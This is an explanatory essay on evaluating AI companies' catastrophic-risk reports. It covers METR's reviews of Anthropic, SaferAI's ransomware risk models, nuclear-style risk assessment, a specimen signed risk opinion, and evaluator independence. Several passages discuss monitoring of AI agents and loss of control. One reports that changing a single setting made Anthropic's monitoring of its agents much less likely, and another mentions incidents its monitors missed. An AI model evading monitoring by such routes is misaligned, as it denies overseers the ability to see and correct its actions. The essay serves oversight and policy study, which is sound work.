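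If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Much of the reassuring evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model, and a company can't cite months of safe public use to justify a decision it has to make before release.

METR wanted future surveys to include more people, use neutral wording, and describe how much access each person had to the model. It also suggested measures that don't depend on employees' opinions, such as how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient and how much companies spend on different parts of AI research.

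### The terms of the review

METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and shared a draft on 14 April. It had access to the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. It also drew on unpublished material from an earlier review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence out of the public report.

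A mutual non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publishing it. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto publication, because the two organisations were still piloting the process. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed publication.

A veto is a serious weakness in an outside review, even if the company never uses it. A reviewer who might lose months of work has a reason to soften the criticism, and readers normally can't know about blocked reviews. Anthropic reduced the second problem by letting METR say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have wondered why if no review had appeared. METR's criticisms were fairly severe, which suggests the veto didn't prevent frank disagreement in this case. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only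 redactions.

On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the updated one took account of two corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The first was to make clear that one employee had never directly answered the key question, and the second was to add the word "modest" to the description of the tool improvements. METR published both and recommended the original to readers. This was a good decision, because someone who read only the updated review might have thought Anthropic had described the survey accurately from the start.

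Neither correction addressed the main problem, which was that the lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. To fix that, Anthropic would have had to ask the employees again rather than just edit the report.

### Later reviews and wider access

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic shows the information to outside evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

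The older terms still applied to one review published a few days later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument about misalignment for METR. The fairly brief review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers couldn't check the evidence behind it. Anthropic again had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, and again made no redactions.

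METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the August section on automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

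Anthropic had more evidence this time. One test measured how often a model could find the cause of research problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. That threshold is a judgment, but readers can see how far each model falls below it and check whether the gap shrinks in the next report. Anthropic rated the risk as "low", with less confidence than before.

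METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is reached when AI's own contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic thought that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by that much.

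The disagreement also affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review. Under the April policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", which is one of the two conditions for a mandatory outside review. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. If the company underestimates how much AI is accelerating research, the policy might not require anyone outside the company to review that estimate.

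## Attempts to put numbers on catastrophic AI risk

METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from automated research was "low", but they may have had very different probabilities in mind. Some researchers have tried to replace such ratings with numbers. The most detailed public attempts are about cyberattacks and come from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. Cybercrime is a comparatively easy place to start because it is already common, so researchers can estimate how much damage it does without AI and then how much AI would add.

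### From steps to a probability

A researcher starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group using an AI model to attack a company. They split the attack into steps that all have to succeed, and give each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that one attempt works. Multiplying that by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives an expected loss. The researcher should also record how uncertain each input is, so the result comes with a range.

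The range can be enormous. If a catastrophe takes four steps and each has a 10% chance, the combined probability is

$$0.10^4 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the researcher knows only that each chance is somewhere between 3% and 30%. The extremes are

$$0.03^4 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}200{,}000} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30^4 \approx \frac{1}{120}$$

so the highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest.

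If the errors in the four steps are unrelated, they are unlikely to all fall at the same extreme. If 3% to 30% is a 90% range for each step, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 1,200. The ends of that range still differ by a factor of 100, and the errors are probably not independent, because someone who overrates AI's usefulness at one step will probably overrate it at the others.

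Some of the inputs come from crime statistics or test results. For the rest, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probability judgements from specialists. In SaferAI's version, each expert answers alone, reads and discusses the others' answers, and then answers again. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement. The researchers then combine the final answers mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that, besides a best guess, the experts give a range and their confidence in it, which is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

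### Five experts and one step

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the risk for a single step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates and deploys working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of the group succeeding at this step without AI at 25%.

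The experts estimated how this would change if the group had an AI model and a particular puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The puzzles came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges that records how long the fastest human team took on each. The researchers chose five, which had taken the fastest teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

They invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The researchers then excluded two of the remaining seven because they had misread the question. The other five were split between two discussion groups, and their final estimates were:

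| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

In its headline result, the study estimated that AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But for the hardest puzzle, the five experts' final estimates averaged 58%, and none was between 38% and 70%.

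Both groups had the same materials. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are neat and isolated, while real malware has to handle many messy problems at once. Running more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the test measures. Group A's average estimate for the hardest puzzle was about 1.9 times Group B's. If the groups disagreed this much about each of four steps, their final estimates would differ by a factor of nearly 13.

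Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Two experts in Group A gave a lower chance for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one, although a better AI model should help an attacker at least as much. One explained that the longer puzzle seemed more tedious than creative. Participants also asked whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time, and how well the company defended itself. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

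The pilot was too small to give reliable percentages, but it showed exactly where the experts disagreed, which a rating of "moderate" from each group would have hidden.

### A full model of ransomware losses

SaferAI published a much larger study in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In their most detailed example, gangs of about ten people lock the files of small and medium-sized businesses, steal data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the expected loss per year is

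$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million}$$

The risk estimate depends on the number of gangs, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the cost to a victim. The researchers calculated the 6.4% chance of success by multiplying the chances they gave to nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. Using the bottom of every step's plausible range gives a 0.1% chance of success, and using the top gives 43%.

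The researchers show how they chose each input. They estimated the number of attacks at 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200 because they trusted the first method most. A critic who prefers 400 can double the final loss to about $205 million and explain why. This is close to what ASOP 41 asks of actuaries, which is to make it possible for another expert to appraise their work.

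They also checked whether the output was reasonable as a whole. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the model implies, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year. An outside estimate for 2024 was $813 million. ASOP 56 recommends this kind of comparison, but it is possible here only because ransomware already exists.

To account for AI, the researchers asked how each input would change if attackers had AI models at five levels of ability. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for this one scenario, each with a range and reasons, followed by a second round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

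The simulated experts also answered the ransomware questions, with these results:

| AI available to the attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that can solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million isn't comparable to the nearly identical $102 million without AI, because the first is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the second is best guesses multiplied together. AI models have improved a lot since then, and OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the second row is probably closer to the present.

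The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities but not about quantities, such as how many more gangs would form. The humans weren't entirely consistent either. One gave an estimate three times lower than the starting figure, apparently through an oversight, and another gave the same answer whatever the AI could do.

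In two of the other scenarios, better AI appeared to reduce the total risk. This was partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker, and partly because leaving rare disasters out of an estimate lowers the average cost. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of costing $10 million and a 10% chance of costing $200 million, for an average of $29 million. If a simulated expert predicts that AI would raise the usual cost to $12 million but leaves out the rare disaster, the average falls to $12 million. The modeled risk drops by more than half even though the expert predicted an increase. Anyone reviewing an estimate of catastrophic risk should check for this mistake, because such estimates are meant to cover rare disasters.

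Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and they don't model better defences. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first.

GovAI, a research centre, has produced similar estimates for other threats. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that experts' median probability of a worm (a program that spreads by itself) causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability had become widely available. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to convert the results of biology tests into estimates of risk.

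### Whether experts are calibrated about AI

All these models depend on the experts' calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Nobody can measure calibration directly for catastrophes that haven't occurred, but the experts' forecasts of AI progress are easier to check.

The clearest result comes from the survey in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models had certain abilities. Most of the experts expected those abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3 model could already match a team of top virologists on a test of one of them, troubleshooting laboratory work in virology.

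If the other abilities have arrived too, the risk is already about five times the experts' baseline by their own figures. This is strong evidence that they underestimated AI progress, but weaker evidence about the 1.5%, which could be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to AI. It also suggests asking experts about risk given a stated level of ability, and using tests to establish whether AI has reached that level. SaferAI's models are built this way, so a wrong forecast about the pace of AI doesn't invalidate them.

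Broad questions produce even more disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The middle 90% of AI models' answers to the same question ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement could mean that they share the same mistakes. The simulated cybersecurity experts also agreed with one another more than the human ones did.

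A larger exercise shows why experts' answers need a check in aggregate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. They counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also a loss of more than $100 billion, so the term covers events of very different sizes. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

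$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

Some experts may believe that a catastrophe by 2031 is 85% likely, but others might lower their answers if they saw the total. The risks probably aren't independent, and if they all had the same cause, the combined chance could be as low as 10%, so someone also needs to ask the experts how much the risks overlap.

### How nuclear regulators use these estimates

Nuclear engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment. They begin with an event such as a loss of grid power, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end with damage to the reactor core.

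For example, suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators that each fail to start 3% of the time, and if both fail, there is a 5% chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

$$0.05 \times 0.03^2 \times 0.05 = 0.00000225$$

per year, or about once in 440,000 years. But the generators might share a fuel supply. If one failure in ten also disables the other generator, the frequency rises to about once in 105,000 years. Much of the skill in these assessments lies in finding such connections. An AI company that counts a filter and a monitoring system as two separate safeguards has the same problem if one trick can get past both.

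The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a joint standard for probabilistic risk assessments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses it, with some qualifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.200. The standard sets requirements for each part of the work, including how analysts choose initiating events, estimate failure rates, allow for human error and handle uncertainty. Unlike ASOP 56, it also requires a peer review by people who neither did nor directly supervised the work they review. The plant's owner must then resolve the reviewers' findings or show that they don't affect the decision the assessment supports.

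Plant owners often use these assessments to request licence changes, such as testing a pump less often. Under the Commission's guidance, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year is very small. Even then, the owner has to show that the plant would keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

The nuclear industry also had trouble with false precision. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first large risk assessment, gave reassuringly low probabilities of a serious accident. In 1978 a review group concluded that the study's methods were valuable but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979 but kept using the method. Engineers' first written standard for such assessments did not appear until 2002.

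*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach in a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, record their assumptions and evidence, and place the likelihood and severity of each risk in a band. The bands are wide, for example spanning a factor of ten, because the researchers don't think anyone can justify precise probabilities for novel risks.

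Giving a wide band is more honest than giving a single figure, but multiplying bands still compounds the uncertainty. In the four-step example, the 3% to 30% range for each step spans a factor of ten, so the product spans a factor of 10,000. Assessors might do better to place the final risk in a band directly and use the steps to check it.

Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why AI is harder to assess than a power plant. An engineer can divide a plant into pumps, valves and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the results. An AI model has no such parts, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated. They compare assessing an AI model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

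### What developers' frameworks contain

Developers have done little to quantify catastrophic risk in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

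Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A clear qualitative test would also have counted as measurable, so the scoring didn't strictly require numbers. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

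Staff at SaferAI wrote the study. The organisation favours numerical estimates, and the criteria reflect its view of good risk management. The scores are based on what the companies had promised, which may differ from what the companies do. They date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, although the new version still allows the company to rate risks in words.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds rather than risk estimates, because abilities are easier to test than risks. Staff also know in advance which result triggers which safeguard, and outsiders can sometimes repeat the test.

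The main weakness of capability thresholds is that two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks. Suppose two models would each add $50 million a year to ransomware losses if criminals could use them freely. One is available for anyone to download, and the other has safeguards that prevent 99% of the added harm. Both cross the same capability threshold, but the first adds $50 million a year in losses and the second adds $500,000. The second model's developer can't show how much its safeguards achieved by estimating capability alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point more generally, arguing that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output.

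### The case for numerical limits

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with limits set in advance. Numerical estimates would let the regulator see how much a risk had changed since the last report and add up the risks from several developers.

The best evidence on this side comes from the details of SaferAI's work. The two groups in the pilot found out why they disagreed, and a reader of the ransomware model can replace one input without rejecting the rest. Touzet and colleagues also surveyed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five use probabilities. But these fields combine them with fixed rules about what must never happen, so their experience doesn't support relying on a numerical limit alone.

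Critics doubt that splitting a risk into steps improves the estimate. One commenter discussing *Quantitative AI risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling, especially when they know more about an AI model than its benchmark scores. The person who replied conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and that some experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they had to estimate.

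Asking experts for both the overall risk and the probability of each step seems better than choosing one. If an expert puts the overall risk at 1 in 1,000 but their probabilities for the steps multiply to 1 in 100,000, they have made a mistake or left out a path to the disaster. Neither method fixes the shortage of experts, though. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that few people understand both AI development and the relevant danger, and that elicitation is expensive. They were interested in using AI models as substitutes, but some objected that nobody had shown this works.

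### The case for structured argument

Other researchers think numbers are inappropriate for some risks, at least for now. The objection is weaker for ordinary cybercrime than for biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while biosecurity experts have to reason mostly about attacks that have never occurred. It still supports multiplying the estimates for each stage, but recommends training in calibration and a wider mix of experts.

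The objection is strongest for loss of human control over AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence for each property that would make this possible, but does not combine the properties into one estimate. They may all be necessary without being sufficient together, and no validated model describes how they interact. Multiplying their probabilities would give the chance that an AI system has all of these properties, not the chance of a catastrophe.

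*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered step-by-step probabilities but chose a different kind of method. In one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and identify how each control could go wrong. For example, if a monitor can halt an AI agent, the analyst considers what happens if the halt order never comes, comes too late, or doesn't reach every copy of the agent. This produces a list of things to fix without anyone having to guess how often each failure will happen, but it doesn't show a regulator whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

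Safety cases can bring this sort of evidence together, but they don't remove the need to assess risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that a safety case should follow from risk management throughout a system's life, including a decision about what level of risk is acceptable. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made from the start, not just because test flights didn't crash. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves what the company already wanted to do.

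Touzet and colleagues want risk models to feed into safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to rest on risk assessment. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether the estimates are good enough to compare with a fixed limit.

Whether a regulator can use an uncertain estimate depends on how far it is from the limit on acceptable risk. The ransomware model put annual losses with the AI of late 2025 between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. If the limit were $100 million, the model would be useless for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, because the range extends far above and below it. If the limit were $5 billion, even the high estimate would be well below it, and a regulator could reasonably accept the result after checking what the model left out. For loss of control, nobody has yet produced a range that a regulator could use in this way.

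## What an actuarial-style standard would ask of an AI risk report

When an estimate is too uncertain to compare with a limit, a regulator can still ask whether it was produced properly. The actuarial rules suggest seven duties for the people who write an AI risk report. The first four come mainly from the American standards on models and communications. The duty to get a review draws more on the British rules, and the duties on signing and discipline come from the rules on insurers' reserves.

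The table applies these duties to Anthropic's risk reports because METR has reviewed parts of them in detail. Other developers' documents might do better or worse.

| Duty | Do Anthropic's reports meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and the users | Yes | Anthropic's policy explains what the reports are for, which two officials act on them, and who else receives them |
| Take responsibility for the main assumptions | Partly | The August report explains the claims behind its misalignment rating, but the company as a whole stands behind them |
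| Disclose reliance on other people's work and judgement | Partly | The February report disclosed a survey of 16 employees but described the answers inaccurately |
| Explain a changed rating | Partly | Anthropic said which incidents led it to raise its misalignment rating, but not which terms in its formula they affected |
| Get a qualified person to review the estimate | Partly | METR reviewed some sections, but Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only in narrow circumstances |
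| Name a person who signs the estimate | No | Two officials approve the report, but neither gives a signed personal opinion on the risk |
| Make the signer answerable to a disciplinary body | No | AI risk assessment has no such body |

Anthropic could fix most of the "partly" rows without any scientific progress. Suppose a company's last report put the chance of a hidden flaw at 20%, the expected harm at 5% of a catastrophe, and the share of harm that safeguards would miss at 20%. Its monitors then fail to notice several incidents, so it raises the last figure to 30%. The risk goes from

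$$0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.002 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.003$$

The company could explain this in one sentence: the risk rose by half because its monitoring was worse than it had thought.

### A specimen opinion

The opinion below is an illustration. The company, the people and the numbers are all invented.

| Section | Specimen text (illustration only) |
|---|---|
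| Purpose | The board of Example AI will use this opinion to decide whether to keep offering Model X to the public with its current safeguards. |
| Harm and period | A biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people between 1 January and 30 June 2027 and would have failed without Model X. |
| Estimate | 1 in 20,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. |
| Assumption 1 | Groups will make an average of 0.5 serious attempts in the period. R. Patel (biosecurity) chose this figure from past cases. |
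| Assumption 2 | Each group has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards. L. Ferris (security) chose this figure from outside testers' results. Management proposed 0.5%, which the signer considers unreasonable. |
| Assumption 3 | If a group gets past the safeguards, there is a 0.5% chance that the model turns a failed attack into a successful one. This is the median answer from five outside virologists. |
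| Dissent | Two of the virologists answered 5%, which would raise the estimate to 1 in 2,000. |
| Reasons to revisit | Someone publishes a way around the safeguards or steals the model. |
| Loss of control over Model X | No opinion. The evidence doesn't support any range. |
| Reviewer | K. Brandt, who has had no financial ties to Example AI in the past four years, considers the range reasonable but would have estimated 1 in 10,000. |
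| Signer | J. Marsh, an employee of Example AI who reports to the board. Signed 15 December 2026. |

The estimate is the product of the three assumptions:

$$0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.005 = 0.00005$$

A reader who thinks groups would get past the safeguards 10% of the time can multiply the estimate by five and get 1 in 4,000, which would be impossible if the report described the risk only as "very low".

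The hardest part to design is the option to give no opinion. If a company could still release a model without an opinion, signers could easily avoid assessing the most worrying risks. A regulator could instead treat "no opinion" as a failure to show that the risk is acceptable, which fits how safety cases start by assuming the system is unsafe. But the company would then have a strong reason to press the signer for a number. The signer would need some protection, such as a rule like the one requiring insurers that replace their actuary to tell the regulator about recent disagreements.

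### Certifying each part

J. Marsh probably can't judge all three assumptions. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help in a laboratory but may know nothing about how people get around its filters, while a security specialist may understand the filters but not the laboratory work. Model behaviour is a third specialty. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) think that assessing whether today's alignment techniques will work on more capable models may take the expertise of a senior alignment researcher.

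Florida's commission on hurricane models deals with this by having experts certify the parts of a model in their own disciplines. The same approach would suit AI risk reports better than a single signature, because each expert would be answerable for something they understand. Patel would certify the number of attempts, Ferris the safeguards, and one of the virologists the laboratory step.

Someone still has to certify the whole estimate, because every part can be right and the total wrong. Suppose half the groups in the specimen are skilled and half are not. The skilled ones have a 4% chance of getting past the safeguards and then a 1% chance of succeeding because of the model. The others have no chance of either. The averages are 2% and 0.5%, exactly as the experts certified. But the average chance per attempt is

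$$0.5 \times (0.04 \times 0.01) + 0.5 \times (0 \times 0) = 0.0002$$

which is twice what the experts get by multiplying their averages. With 0.5 attempts expected, the risk is 1 in 10,000, the reviewer's figure. Neither specialist made a mistake in their own field. The lead signer's main job would be to look for connections like this one, so that person should know more about probability than about viruses.

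### The beginnings of a profession

AI evaluators, who test models and audit companies' safety practices, are the obvious people to review these opinions. In an October 2026 CalMatters story, carried by Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, Khari Johnson describes them as a new class of professionals whom policymakers increasingly turn to. They sign contracts with the companies they assess and rely on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they need to be careful if they want companies to invite them back.

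The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written AEF-1, a voluntary standard for third-party evaluations. Under it, a developer can't have organisational or financial control over its evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has adopted it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Evaluators use its checklist to report whether they currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left last month can answer no. METR answered no in a recent assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned this from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. By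 comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any stake held in them by a competitor of the developer they assess, but it doesn't clearly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. This doesn't show that anyone made a finding milder or harsher, but it would be easy to add a question about the past four years and any pending job offers.

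In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman describes how staff and donors connect many of the forum's members to the AI industry. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave very few evaluators, so Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban impractical. They prefer disclosure and limits on evaluators moving straight to a company they have assessed.

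Others are working on the audits themselves. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for auditing AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. A reviewer like K. Brandt could state the level of the review, so that readers don't mistake a week-long audit for continuous checking. A ten-member network that includes the United States, Britain and the European Union has also published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), but it covers only automated tests.

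California has gone furthest towards licensing. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said in 2025 that the registry was meant to help identify reliable auditors in case the law later required audits. Registration is a useful start, but it doesn't show that an auditor can tell a good estimate of pandemic risk from a bad one. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to require evaluators inside AI companies and whether to define an adequate audit.

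### Who would write and enforce the rules

Evaluators could write the rules themselves, as American actuaries do. They know the work best, but they depend on a handful of companies for access, and their profession is too young to have much of a reputation to protect. The British arrangement looks safer, with an outside body making the final decisions and evaluators doing much of the drafting. California considered something similar. The June version of its verification bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered at a July hearing, concerned a state commission on AI safety standards.

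Private reviewers may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for federal testing, notes that only about five frontier developers exist. A government-run system could therefore be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. But a regulator would need enough staff to keep up with every new model, and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

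If the reviewers stay private, they will need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would help to start. An evaluator who criticised one company would then be less likely to lose income. The company could still refuse them access in future, unless a regulator had the power to require it.

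Enforcement could begin with the agencies that already receive risk documents. New York's new AI office, for example, will belong to the department that regulates the state's insurers. It might be able to reject unsigned opinions, or ones that don't list their assumptions, long before anyone sets up a disciplinary board. Removal from a registry like California's could eventually serve as a penalty for individuals.

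### What reviewers inside the company could see

A reviewer who receives only a finished report can criticise its reasoning but has to trust its inputs. Charnock and colleagues, writing for GovAI in September 2026, propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could test the company's monitoring systems directly, interview staff, attend meetings, and read incident reports, safety cases and board minutes. The company would have to give them a specific reason for refusing any relevant request.

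In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting mislabelled the agents' activity and made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR thought that people who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure would be unlikely to notice this flaw.

A flaw like this can ruin a risk estimate. Suppose a report assumes that monitoring stops 95% of harmful actions, but half of the agents' activity bypasses the monitors. The share that monitoring stops is really

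$$0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$$

so the share it misses is 52.5%, more than ten times the 5% in the report. An outside reader would have no way of finding this out.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They compare continuous assessment with the oversight of nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant. Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the company's staff, so under the proposal they would rotate or have colleagues outside the company check their findings. The company could redact sensitive information from the reports, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and say whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions.

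Under the proposal, the company would also make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing its response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to the government. The employee's role is close to an appointed actuary's, but the employee would answer for the company's response to the assessment, not for its risk estimate. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, doesn't ask for a signed estimate either. It does ask companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements with each other and with employees. Those disagreements would fit naturally in a dissent section like the one in the specimen.

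Embedded reviewers would be most useful for checking assumptions about safeguards. The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, and working at a company's office wouldn't help them estimate how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack. The work can also be expensive and take longer than planned. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, the visit grew from two days to six, and using AI to analyse the records cost about $400,000.

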